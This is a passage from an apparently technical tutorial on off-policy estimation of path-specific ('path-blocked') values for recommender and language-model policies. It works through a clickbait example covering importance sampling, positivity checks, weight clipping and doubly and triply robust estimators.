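For a single step with no intermediate variable, the draw gives the same formula as at the start of this section. With cross-world independence, the 0.42 for bait is the average click rate if each visitor kept their own baseline state. Without that assumption, it is still the click rate if everyone saw bait and then had their state set by a draw that comes out hooked 20% of the time.

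### Is a random draw good enough?

Miles argues that these random-draw effects don't measure what people usually mean by an effect through a mediator. Such a measure should be zero if the action doesn't change anyone's outcome through the mediator. Miles proves that random-draw effects can be nonzero even then when there is a recanting witness.

In the recommender version of the counterexample, the population has two halves. Bait hooks people in the first half, but being hooked doesn't change how often they click. In the second half, content doesn't affect anyone's state, but hooked people click more. So nobody clicks more because bait hooked them. Drawing states from the whole population, however, gives people in the second half states that bait would produce only in the first, and the measured effect can come close to a quarter on a scale from 0 to 1. If the log recorded beforehand which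 half each person belonged to, drawing within each half would fix the problem. But in the counterexample, the action itself affects the relevant variable, so the analyst can't use it that way.

Miles shows that ruling out such cases requires a further assumption, and that even then the effect can have the wrong sign. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, whom Miles quotes, may still be right to expect such cases only in "extremely unusual settings".

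It is hard to say in general how often the two kinds of effect disagree. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, studied a closely related effect that replaces only the recanting witness with a random draw. In simulations covering 320 settings, it differed in sign from the ordinary path-specific effect 5% to 43% of the time, depending on the scenario, and the two ranked the pathways differently 15% to 56% of the time. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between a person's values of the witness under the two actions, which is the overlap that the notifications log doesn't show. The simulations don't give an error rate for recommenders, because they deliberately included people whom the action affected in opposite directions and they ranked pathways, not actions. They do suggest that the difference between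 the two kinds of effect can matter in practice.

Someone designing a training objective can reply that they need only a score the system can't raise by changing people, not an explanation of why anyone clicked. The draw provides such a score because it comes from the default policy and the candidate's actions don't influence it. Miles allows for this kind of use. The effect compares two interventions, each of which sets the action and then draws the mediator, and this comparison is meaningful even if it doesn't reveal the mechanism. Farquhar and colleagues define the objective with a nested counterfactual, but in effect they already rely on draws, because the state and policy baselines they propose for computing it are distributions to sample from.

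I think this reply works for the incentive.

It supports the ranking less strongly, because the draw can pair people with states they would never have been in. An action that does well with those pairings may do worse with real ones.

### Rows that have to exist

Both formulas need the reward that follows the candidate action in each state that the default produces. In the one-step case, the condition is

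$$P(z\mid \bar a,w)>0\;\Rightarrow\;P(z\mid a,w)>0$$

for every context *w*, and the log must contain both actions in that context. For the running example, this means that some people must have seen bait and stayed calm. The condition runs in one direction only. If bait produced a state that balanced content never does, the formula would give that state zero weight, and its click rate wouldn't matter.

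If bait hooked everyone, 80% of the baseline weight would fall on a click rate that nobody has observed. Bait's value could then be anything from 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to 0.18 + 0.8 = 0.98. A regression model would still produce an estimate by extrapolating from other people or other content, but its output might not show that it had extrapolated.

It is therefore worth counting rows before fitting anything. For each context, list the states that occur after the default action and the share of default rows in each. Then count the candidate rows in the same states, and add up the default shares wherever that count falls below some minimum *m*:

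$$\hat u(w)=\sum_z \hat P(z\mid\bar a,w)\;\mathbf{1}[\,n(a,z,w)<m\,]$$

With *m* = 1, $\hat u(w)$ is the share of the baseline for which the log has no candidate rows. Since a click rate lies between 0 and 1, the missing rates leave a range of possible values $\hat u(w)$ wide. A larger *m*, such as 30, also counts states with too few rows for a usable average.

The count has to be done separately for each context, as this invented log with the usual overall rates shows:

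| Visitors | Calm after balanced | Calm after bait | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 900 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0 |
| Returning | 700 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0.7 |
| All, ignoring context | 1,600 of 2,000 | 600 of 2,000 | 0 |

The log has 600 calm people who saw bait, but they are all new visitors, which the pooled count doesn't show. For returning visitors, 70% of the baseline has no matching rows. Over the whole population, this leaves a range of possible path-blocked values for bait that is 0.35 wide, more than the gap between bait's ordinary and path-blocked values.

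An empty cell can also occur by chance. If there are no calm people in 1,000 bait rows, their true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3%, but finding none in 20 rows is compatible with a rate as high as 14%. If the logging policy seldom showed bait to returning visitors, the platform can collect more rows. If bait hooks every returning visitor, more data won't help, and the analyst can only report a range, restrict the estimate to new visitors, or choose a different baseline.

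The rows become scarcer as the number of steps grows. Suppose each visit has the same chances as in the running example, independently of earlier visits. A visitor then stays calm through five visits about 33% of the time with balanced content, but only about 0.24% of the time with bait. A third of the baseline would therefore depend on 0.24% of the bait histories.

The formula with *q* and *v* is less demanding, because it assumes that only the current state matters. It uses single steps, so the analyst can pool rows from all visits and check each combination of robust state, delicate state and action. The analyst needs to look for combinations that pair a robust state produced by the candidate with a delicate state produced by the default. In the notifications example, these include calm subscribers. The log contains some, since one subscriber in five is calm, but it would have none if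 notifications hooked everyone who turned them on.

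## Reweighting logged interactions by importance sampling

Even when a log contains the right rows, their proportions are usually wrong. In the running example, bait leaves only 30% of visitors calm, but 80% are calm in the baseline. Importance sampling corrects the proportions by multiplying each logged reward by a weight. This requires the probabilities of actions and states, but not a model of how people click.

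### The ordinary weight

Let $\mu$ be the logging policy and $\pi$ the candidate. To estimate the candidate's ordinary value, multiply each reward by the action ratio $\pi(a\mid x)/\mu(a\mid x)$, where *x* is the context, and average over the whole log. The logging probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\mu(A\mid x)}R\right]=\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid a,x]=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid a,x]$$

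Reweighting works as long as the logging policy has some chance of taking each action the candidate policy might take. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) calls the method inverse propensity scoring and notes that it suits advertising and recommendation, where a company knows its own past policy much better than it knows how users respond. But the estimates have high variance when the two policies differ a lot.

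Suppose the logging policy in the running example shows each content type half the time, and the candidate always shows bait. Bait rows get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and balanced rows get 0. The weighted mean is 0.5 × 2 × 0.72 = 0.72, which is bait's ordinary value.

### The state weight

The path-blocked version multiplies the action ratio by a state weight, which is the probability of the observed delicate state under the default, divided by its probability given the logged action:

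$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\times\frac{P(z\mid \bar a,x)}{P(z\mid a,x)}$$

The denominator cancels the actual distribution of people between calm and hooked under bait, and the numerator replaces it with the distribution under the default. Nabi and colleagues use this estimator for a single treatment decision and prove that it converges to the right answer if the models of treatment choice and adherence are both correct.

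| Logged row | Share of log | Action ratio | State weight | Weight | Click rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bait, calm | 0.15 | 2 | 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 | 5.33 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Bait, hooked | 0.35 | 2 | 0.2/0.7 = 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.42, as before. Balanced rows have zero weight, but the estimate still depends on them because the 0.8 and 0.2 in the numerators come from them.

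### How much of the log is left

Unequal weights waste data. The usual measure of the waste is the second moment of the weights, meaning the average of their squares. Since correct weights average 1, the second moment is 1 when all the weights are equal and rises as they spread out. Dividing the number of rows by it gives the effective sample size, which an analyst can compute from the log as

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

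*Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) explains the effective sample size as the number of samples drawn directly from the distribution of interest that would give about the same variance as the weighted log.

For ordinary evaluation of bait, the second moment of the weights is 0.5 × 2² = 2, so the effective sample is 50% of the log. For path-blocked evaluation, the second moment is 0.15 × 5.33² + 0.35 × 0.571² = 4.38, so the effective sample is about 23%. The state weight alone accounts for a factor of 2.19, so it would reduce the effective sample by more than half even if every row were a bait row.

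With 1,000 rows, and treating the probabilities in the weights as known, the standard errors are about 0.035 for the path-blocked value and 0.030 for the ordinary one. They are closer than the effective sample sizes would imply because effective sample size doesn't account for rewards. The heavily weighted rows belong to calm people, who don't click 70% of the time, and weighting a reward of zero leaves it at zero. The difference between bait's 0.42 and balanced content's 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.05, so 1,000 rows are barely enough to separate them.

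### Weights for several steps

For a sequence of *T* steps, the weight of a logged history is a product of action ratios and state weights:

$$W=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t,z_t)}\;\times\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{q(z_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t})}{P(z_{t+1}\mid s_t,z_t,a_t)}$$

Here *q* is the previous section's distribution over delicate trajectories under the default policy. It is computed for the visitor's known starting state and split into one factor per step. The estimate is the average of *W* times the total reward.

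The denominator of the state weight must condition on the logged robust state and action, because it cancels the process that actually produced $z_{t+1}$. The numerator must not condition on the robust state $s_t$, because after reweighting, $s_t$ is a state the candidate produced. It may condition only on the starting state and the earlier delicate states, averaging over the robust states that the default would have produced.

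The multi-step weights of Nabi and colleagues give the wrong answer here, because their numerator conditions on the patient's health so far, which suits their target but not this one. In the notifications example, the default leaves 44% of people hooked, so a subscriber who saw bait gets a weight of 2 × 0.44/0.8 = 1.1 if hooked and 2 × 0.56/0.2 = 5.6 if calm. The weighted mean is 4.32 clicks, which is the correct value. If the numerator also conditions on the subscription, it equals the denominator, because content affects the state only through notifications. Every state weight is then 1, and the estimate is 5.4, bait's full ordinary value.

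Over several steps, the second moments multiply. If ten visits are independent and each has the running example's probabilities, the second moment of the whole weight is $2^{10}$ = 1,024 for ordinary evaluation and $4.38^{10}$, or about 2.6 million, for path-blocked evaluation. Path-blocked evaluation therefore needs about 2.6 million logged histories to get as much information as one history from the mixed condition would give. The largest possible weight, for a visitor who saw bait ten times and stayed calm throughout, is about 19 million. Such visitors make up about 6 in a billion of the logged histories but 11% of the baseline.

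*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a general bound on the error of ordinary importance sampling. If no action ratio exceeds *C* and the process lasts *H* steps, the error is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C^H/n}$ for *n* histories. For the path-blocked weight, *C* has to bound the product of the action ratio and the state weight, so it rises from 2 to 5.33 in the running example. Jiang and Xie add that the exponential growth with *H* is partly artificial. In a problem with a single state, two actions and a logging policy that picks between them at random, a moderately sized log contains everything needed to evaluate any policy. Importance sampling still needs exponentially many histories, because it treats each sequence of actions as a separate case.

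### Remedies that keep the product

An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so each reward needs only the ratios up to its own step. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) calls this sequential importance sampling. The same argument applies to the state weights, because *q* splits into one factor per step. Per-step weights add no bias, but their second moment stays small only for early rewards. In the ten-visit example, it is 4.38 for the first visit's reward, about 1,600 for the fifth's, and 2.6 million for the tenth's.

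Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of rows. The estimate then stays within the range of the observed rewards, and it no longer jumps when the log happens to contain too many rows with large weights. With 1,000 rows of the running example, self-normalisation lowers the standard error from 0.035 to 0.032 for the path-blocked value, and from 0.030 to 0.020 for the ordinary one. It also introduces a bias that shrinks as the log grows but can be severe when few rows carry weight. With one usable history, for example, the weights cancel and the estimate equals that history's reward.

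Clipping replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. *PERRY* (2025) sets the cap at the square root of the sample size, following Ionides, who showed that this balances bias against variance at the best rate as the sample grows. For 1,000 single visits, the cap is about 32, which is higher than every weight in the running example, so clipping changes nothing. For 1,000 ten-visit histories, the same cap would remove about 99% of the total weight.

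The bias from clipping has a direction. In the running example, any cap between 0.571 and 5.33 affects only calm people who saw bait, and the estimate for a large log becomes:

| Cap | Plain average for bait | Self-normalised average for bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

The plain average falls because clipping reduces the weight on some clicks. The self-normalised average for bait rises towards 0.72 because clipping shifts the weighted mix of people back towards the mix that bait produces. The self-normalised average for balanced content stays at 0.52, so bait overtakes it once the cap is below about 2.3. A state weight is large exactly when the action has made a normal state rare, so clipping tends to restore the credit for influence that the objective was meant to remove.

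Whether clipping is worth this depends on how large the weights can get. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports benchmark tests in which the logging policy gave every action a probability of at least 0.02, so no weight could exceed 50, and clipping made no difference. When this minimum was lowered to 0.005, clipping reduced the median error from 0.111 to 0.090. A platform can set a minimum probability for its own actions, such as showing bait at least 2% of the time, but not for people's states, because it can't ensure that at least 2% of people stay calm after seeing bait.

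### Ratios of long-run distributions

The other remedy drops the product over time and weights the data by how often people are in each state in the long run, rather than by how likely a whole history is. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) developed weights of this kind for a study that sent phone notifications to 1,565 medical interns over six months and recorded their steps, sleep and mood. Most of the effect on mood was delayed, so an analysis of single days would have missed it.

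Ge and colleagues want to divide the effect of a target policy, compared with a control policy, into parts that pass through steps and sleep and parts that don't. For one of these parts, they imagine a mixed process in which the control policy chooses the actions while the mediators (steps and sleep) behave as if the target policy had chosen the actions. A path-blocked value also needs a mixed process, so their ratios can be adapted to it, although they don't propose this. The candidate takes the role of their control policy, which chooses actions, and the default takes the role of their target policy, which generates the mediator.

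Swapping the roles is not enough, because their mediator is drawn given the current state, and that would include the robust state the candidate produced. The adapted state weight has to use the default's long-run probability of moving from one delicate state to the next, averaged over robust states:

$$\rho=\frac{q(z'\mid z)}{P(z'\mid s,z,a)}$$

Now let $\omega(s,z)$ be the share of time that people spend in state $(s,z)$ in the mixed process, divided by the share in the log. The path-blocked average reward per step is

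$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\omega(s,z)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s,z)}{\mu(a\mid s,z)}\,\rho\,R\right]$$

which has three factors however long the process runs. To estimate $\omega$, Ge and colleagues use the fact that a process in its long-run state looks the same today and tomorrow. In the adapted form, this means that for every function *f* of the state,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\omega(s,z)\left\{f(s,z)-\frac{\pi(a\mid s,z)}{\mu(a\mid s,z)}\,\rho\,f(s',z')\right\}\right]=0$$

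The analyst picks a flexible form for $\omega$, scales it to average 1, and solves these equations for many choices of *f* at once.

In the ten-visit example, nothing carries over between visits, so $\omega$ is 1 everywhere and the weights are again 0, 0.571 and 5.33. A log of 1,000 histories works like 10,000 single rows, with a standard error of about 0.011 for the click rate per visit.

This large gain in precision depends on several assumptions. The adapted weight is exact only if the default's next delicate state depends on the past only through the current delicate state. That fails if, for instance, notifications turned on weeks ago still affect moods under the default. A long-run average also ignores the state each person started in, whereas the original objective scores an action from the person's current state. The ratio $\omega$ must also be estimated, and errors in it don't average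 out. In simulations modelled on the interns' data, Ge and colleagues found that estimates based only on ratios stayed biased as the data grew, and that combining the ratios with fitted models worked better. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) warns that long-run ratios remain imprecise when the policy under evaluation often visits states and actions that are rare in the logs.

### When nobody recorded the logging probabilities

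All these weights divide by the logging policy's probabilities. If the platform didn't save them, the analyst has to estimate them by fitting a model that predicts the logged actions. But Zhou and colleagues prove that, in large samples, a fitted logging policy gives ordinary importance sampling a lower variance than the true one does. For example, if a log of 1,000 rows happens to contain 520 bait rows, dividing by 0.52 instead of the true 0.5 corrects for the surplus. Fitting the model on longer histories increases the bias in small samples. It also lowers the variance further, except for long-run ratios, where it increases the variance.

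Those results assume that the fitted model can represent the true policy. A small practical example is Ozolcer and Bae's (2025) *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, which studied a chatbot with seven users and 280 rated turns. Because the space of possible replies is enormous, they treated the action as two choices, which tool to call (if any) and whether to answer concisely or in detail. They fitted a classifier to reconstruct the probability of each choice, clipped the weights at 50, and used a self-normalised estimate for the part of the reward that measured tool outcomes and engagement.

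Clipping affected at most 0.29% of the weights, so the fitted probabilities were rarely tiny, but they could still be inaccurate. The classifier's calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools. If the true probability of a tool call was 0.2 and the classifier overestimated it by 0.157, the weight for a policy that always calls the tool would be 2.8 instead of 5.

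Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. The same policy appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. Both results are tentative because the data came from only seven users. Ozolcer and Bae don't claim to estimate long-term value, since they weight each turn separately and take the conversation up to that point as given.

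### Language models

If the action is a whole reply, the action ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, the word fragments that a language model generates one at a time. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with the length of the reply. A candidate that makes each token 1% more likely than the logging model did makes a 500-token reply 145 times as likely.

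Researchers who train language models on older samples often face this problem, and they address it by changing the weight. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard practice of correcting each token separately, and *VESPO* describes using the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example above, the geometric mean turns the weight of 145 into 1.01. The smaller weight may be acceptable for keeping a training step stable, but using it to estimate the candidate's value would give a result close to the logging model's value, whatever the candidate was like.

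Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested importance sampling on 4,961 prompts, with Llama 3.3 70B as the logging model. One candidate was a clone that used the same model and prompt with a different random seed. Its weights should all have been 1, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual sample. They suspect the cause was differences in how the system split text into tokens, or randomness in the service that computed the probabilities. For the other three candidates, the effective sample size was below 1%.

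They then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample of those three candidates above 80%. The estimates still put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time, no better than chance, because smoothing had made the weights more equal without adding any relevant replies to the log. To measure how well the log covered each candidate, Landesberg and Narayan took the region that contains 90% of the candidate's own replies and calculated the share of logged replies inside it. The share was 80% for the clone but only 19% to 49% for the others. They advise against relying on logged data when this share is below 70%.

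Generating new replies and having a calibrated model grade them ranked 94% of pairs correctly. New replies are just as easy to generate when estimating a path-blocked value, but the grader would have to predict how a person in the baseline state reacts to them. The state weight is also hard to estimate because its denominator is the probability of a user's state given the reply. If every reply is unique, the log contains each one only once, so the analyst needs a model to estimate how it usually affects people.

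Often even the token probabilities are missing, because a company offers its model only as a service. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that logs can also come from a mixture of policies whose overall probabilities nobody can write down. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compares replies by meaning instead. It converts them into numerical vectors and weights the logged replies so that their vectors collectively resemble the candidate's. In estimates of how often people preferred GPT-4's replies in the Chatbot Arena data, importance sampling with estimated ratios was off by 0.41 on average and *OTROPE* by 0.03 to 0.05. Most of that gain seems to come from combining the weights with scores from other language models, because on a second dataset, *OTROPE*'s reweighting without those scores had an error of 0.26, the same as importance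 sampling.

*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao et al., 2025) studies a setting closer to the recommender, where a system picks a prompt, a language model uses it to write a film description, and the user clicks or doesn't. The weight is computed over a neighbourhood of similar sentences, which lowers the variance. A wider neighbourhood adds bias, because it treats different sentences as the same. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes a coarser version that groups actions into clusters. For a path-blocked objective, the neighbours would have to be similar in their effect on people's states as well as in meaning. A sober headline and a lurid one about the same event may be close in meaning, but treating them as one action would average away the difference the objective is meant to detect.

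### What to report

An estimate from weighted logs should come with the effective sample size, both for the action ratios alone and for the full weights. In the running example these are 50% and 23%, and the drop comes from blocking the path. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), an evaluation of treatment policies for stroke patients, cites 10% as a common minimum. Its log of 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, and a largest weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The effective sample size should be computed from the raw weights, because Landesberg and Narayan's smoothed weights had an acceptable effective sample size but ranked policies at random.

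It helps to report the largest weights separately, with their share of the total. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* found that larger maximum weights went with larger errors on all five datasets it tested. The average weight is also worth checking, because it should be close to 1. A typical ten-visit history in which the visitor saw only bait includes three calm visits and has a weight of about 3. A log of 1,000 histories will contain about one of these, which makes the average weight about 0.003. The average is this low because the log is missing the rare visitors who carry most of the weight, and no statistic computed from the remaining rows can show how they would have clicked.

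Analysts who clip should report the share of weights that the cap affects. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), which evaluates policies that recommend treatment in intensive care, limits each step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20. It reports that 47% to 48% of the ratios for its main policy fell outside those limits, compared with 91.8% for a policy that always took the action with the highest predicted value. This share doesn't measure how far outside the limits the ratios fell, so analysts should also recompute the estimate under several caps. In a simulated advertising system, *Beyond IPS* (2026) found that raising the cap from 10 to 20 or 100 changed the error by at most 0.52 percentage points. In the running example, by contrast, lowering the cap on a self-normalised estimate from 3 to 2 changes the top-ranked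 option from balanced content to bait.

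## Doubly and multiply robust estimators

Importance sampling needs accurate probabilities for actions and states. A plug-in estimate, which inserts fitted models into the identifying formula, needs accurate models of states and clicks but no action probabilities. A doubly robust estimator uses both kinds of information by starting from a plug-in estimate and adding a weighted average of the fitted model's errors on the logged rows.

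For the ordinary value of a policy $\pi$, write $\hat m(x,a)$ for the fitted average reward of action *a* in context *x*, and $\hat\mu$ for the fitted or recorded logging probabilities. The estimate is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat m(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\big\{r_i-\hat m(x_i,a_i)\big\}\right]$$

In the running example, suppose the reward model predicts a click rate of 0.60 for bait when the true rate is 0.72. Bait rows then have an average error of 0.12. They make up half the log and carry a weight of 2, so the correction adds 0.12 and the estimate is 0.72. Now suppose the reward model is right, but the analyst thinks the logging policy showed bait 40% of the time instead of 50%. The weight becomes 2.5, but it multiplies errors that average zero, so the estimate stays at 0.72. Importance sampling alone would give 0.90. If both models are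 wrong, the estimate is 0.60 + 0.5 × 2.5 × 0.12 = 0.75. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it is correct in large samples if either model is correct.

### Two corrections for the path-blocked value

The path-blocked value depends on three fitted models, for actions, states and rewards. Nabi and colleagues give a three-part estimator for it, extending one that Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser published in 2012. Let $\hat m(a,z,x)$ be the fitted reward for action *a* in delicate state *z*, and let

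$$\hat\eta(x)=\sum_z \hat m(a,z,x)\,\hat P(z\mid\bar a,x)$$

be the plug-in estimate in context *x*, where *a* is the candidate action and $\bar a$ the default. The estimator averages the following over all rows of the log:

$$\hat\eta(x_i)+\frac{\mathbf 1[a_i=\bar a]}{\hat\mu(\bar a\mid x_i)}\big\{\hat m(a,z_i,x_i)-\hat\eta(x_i)\big\}+\frac{\mathbf 1[a_i=a]}{\hat\mu(a\mid x_i)}\,\frac{\hat P(z_i\mid\bar a,x_i)}{\hat P(z_i\mid a,x_i)}\big\{r_i-\hat m(a,z_i,x_i)\big\}$$

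The middle term corrects the state model. It averages the reward model's predictions for the candidate action over the actual states of people who got the default action, and compares that average with the plug-in estimate. The last term corrects the reward model. It compares the actual rewards of people who got the candidate action with the model's predictions, using the same weights as importance sampling. Balanced rows had a weight of zero in the previous section, but here they supply one of the two corrections.

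Suppose the reward model predicts a click rate of 0.5 for calm people who see bait, when the true rate is 0.3. The plug-in estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. The logged rows for calm people who saw bait have an average error of -0.2 and represent 80% of the baseline after weighting, so the last term subtracts 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and leaves 0.42.

Suppose instead that the reward model is right but the state model predicts that balanced content hooks 50% of people instead of 20%. The plug-in estimate is 0.60. In the balanced rows, where only 20% are hooked, the average prediction is 0.42, so the middle term subtracts 0.18. The table adds the remaining combinations. "Action" means that the analyst assumes the logging policy shows bait 40% of the time.

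| Wrong models | Plug-in | State correction | Reward correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Reward | 0.58 | 0 | -0.16 | 0.42 |
| State | 0.60 | -0.18 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Action | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Reward and state | 0.70 | -0.12 | -0.10 | 0.48 |
| Reward and action | 0.58 | 0 | -0.20 | 0.38 |
| State and action | 0.60 | -0.15 | 0 | 0.45 |

Nabi and colleagues prove the general result that the estimator is correct in large samples if any two of the three models are correct. This property is usually called triple robustness, though the name is slightly confusing. A platform that recorded its own logging probabilities already has a correct action model, so only one of the other two models needs to be correct.

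In the table, every plug-in estimate for bait that uses a wrong state or reward model exceeds balanced content's 0.52, so an analyst using any of them would choose bait. The corrected estimates all rank balanced content first, but this is partly luck. When both models are wrong, the remaining error is 0.06, the product of the reward model's error of 0.2 and the state model's error of 0.3. If the reward model had predicted 0.7 for calm people who see bait, the error would have been 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and bait would have ranked first with 0.54.

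The correction also needs calm bait rows. If bait hooked everyone, the log would contain none, so the prediction of 0.5 would go uncorrected and the estimator would return 0.58.

With 1,000 rows and correct models, the standard error for bait is about 0.032, compared with 0.035 for plain importance sampling in the previous section. Unlike the 0.035, the 0.032 includes uncertainty about how many people are hooked by balanced content. Nabi and colleagues derive the estimator from the efficient influence function, which gives the smallest large-sample variance available without further assumptions. The gain hardly matters in an example this small, because an analyst could use the raw frequencies in the log for every model, and the plug-in, the weighted average and the three-part estimator would then give identical estimates. The estimates differ when there are too many contexts or states to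 rely on raw frequencies and the analyst has to use fitted models.

### Cross-fitting and convergence rates

Analysts usually fill those gaps with flexible methods such as boosted trees or neural networks, which can fit the noise in their training data. If a reward model memorises the log, its errors on the logged clicks are all zero, so the correction is also zero, even if the model predicts other people's clicks badly.

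Cross-fitting avoids this. The analyst divides the log into, say, five parts, fits all the models on four of them, and computes the estimator's terms on the fifth. The analyst repeats this for each part, so that every row's term comes from models fitted without that row, and then averages the terms over all rows. Visits by the same person should stay in the same part, because otherwise the models may be fitted on data from the people they are evaluated on.

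The models still have to be reasonably accurate, and Ou and colleagues work out how accurate for estimators of this type. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where *n* is the number of independent histories in the log. The errors of flexible models usually shrink more slowly. A plug-in estimate passes these errors on directly, so they can dominate the sampling error and make a confidence interval meaningless. In the corrected estimators, only products of errors remain, like the 0.2 × 0.3 above, so it is enough for every model's error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 histories, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01, so two models with errors below 0.1 leave a combined error below 0.01. A very accurate model can also compensate for a poor one, provided the product of their errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

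### Regressions in place of densities

The three-part estimator uses the probability of each delicate state. This probability is easy to estimate when the states are "calm" and "hooked", but much harder when the state is a mood score with many decimal places or a dozen survey answers, because the analyst must then estimate a conditional density.

Miles, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *On semiparametric estimation of a path-specific effect*, avoid the density by turning the question around with Bayes' rule:

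$$\frac{P(z\mid\bar a,x)}{P(z\mid a,x)}=\frac{P(\bar a\mid z,x)}{P(a\mid z,x)}\times\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(\bar a\mid x)}$$

The right side needs only models that predict which action a person got, one that uses their state and one that doesn't. Each is a classifier with two possible outputs, however complicated the state is. In 1,000 rows of the running example, 400 calm people saw balanced content and 150 saw bait. The ratio is 400/150 = 2.67, which is the state weight from the previous section.

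Separately fitted classifiers can give inconsistent predictions, though. For example, if an action has no effect on the state, the predictions with and without the state must agree, but those of two separately fitted models may not. Miles and colleagues describe how to choose compatible forms for the models.

Regressions can replace the density in the plug-in estimate too. The analyst first fits the click rate in each state from the bait rows, which gives 0.3 and 0.9. The analyst then uses these rates to predict a click rate for each person in the balanced rows, based on that person's state, and averages the predictions. The average is 0.42, and the analyst never had to estimate the probability of being calm.

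### Fixed sequences of actions

Ou and colleagues extend both approaches to repeated actions with any number of variables in between. The analyst assigns each intermediate variable the action history it should respond to, either the candidate's or the default's. Their density-based estimator fits a distribution for every intermediate variable. Their regression-based estimator works backwards. It regresses the reward on everything that came before it, then regresses those predictions on everything before the last intermediate variable, and so on to the start. Each regression uses rows with the action history assigned to the variable in question. At each variable, the estimator adds a weighted correction, with weights computed using Bayes' rule.

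The two estimators tolerate different mistakes. The density-based estimator's models fall into blocks. One block contains all the action models. Another contains the reward model and the models of the intermediate variables that follow the same actions as the reward. The models of the remaining intermediate variables are grouped by the action sequence those variables follow, with one block per sequence. The estimator is correct in large samples if at most one block is wrong. When there is a single default sequence, this is the two-out-of-three rule. In general, a block is right only if all its models are right, and the state block for ten visits contains ten models.

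At every intermediate variable, the regression-based estimator needs either the regression that predicts later rewards or the one that predicts past actions to be correct. A similar either-or condition applies at every new action. Which model is correct can change from one variable or action to the next.

Robustness doesn't help if the formula describes the wrong quantity. In the notifications example, if the analyst cuts only the direct arrows from content to state, the estimators will still converge to 5.4, bait's full ordinary value. These estimators apply to path-specific effects without a recanting witness. They also don't protect against hidden common causes, which a later section covers.

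The estimator of Díaz and colleagues is the closest match for an objective that draws the delicate state at random. It runs two chains of regressions for each possible trajectory of delicate states. One chain predicts the reward if people take the candidate's actions while their states follow that trajectory. The other estimates how often the trajectory occurs under the default. In the notifications example, combining the two chains gives the same 4.32 clicks as before. Their final estimator adds corrections that make it doubly robust and allow flexible regressions. It also pools all trajectories into one dataset so that each regression only has to be fitted once.

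### Simulations of the 2026 estimators

Ou and colleagues tested their two estimators on simulated data with two binary treatments, two continuous intermediate variables after each treatment, and a continuous outcome. In the target quantity, one variable of each pair responded to the active treatments, while the other variable and the outcome responded to the reference treatments. They generated 1,000 datasets at each of five sample sizes, from 500 to 8,000 people.

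When every model had the correct form, the average error was at most 0.002, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value between 94.9% and 96.6% of the time. The estimator that avoids densities was almost as precise as the other one.

A second experiment compared simple regressions that omitted the nonlinear and interaction terms in the true process with Super Learner, which combines boosted trees, random forests and other methods.

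| Estimator | Models | Bias, 500 people | Bias, 8,000 people | Coverage, 500 | Coverage, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-based | Simple | -0.031 | -0.031 | 95.7% | 88.3% |
| Density-based | Super Learner | -0.003 | 0.001 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
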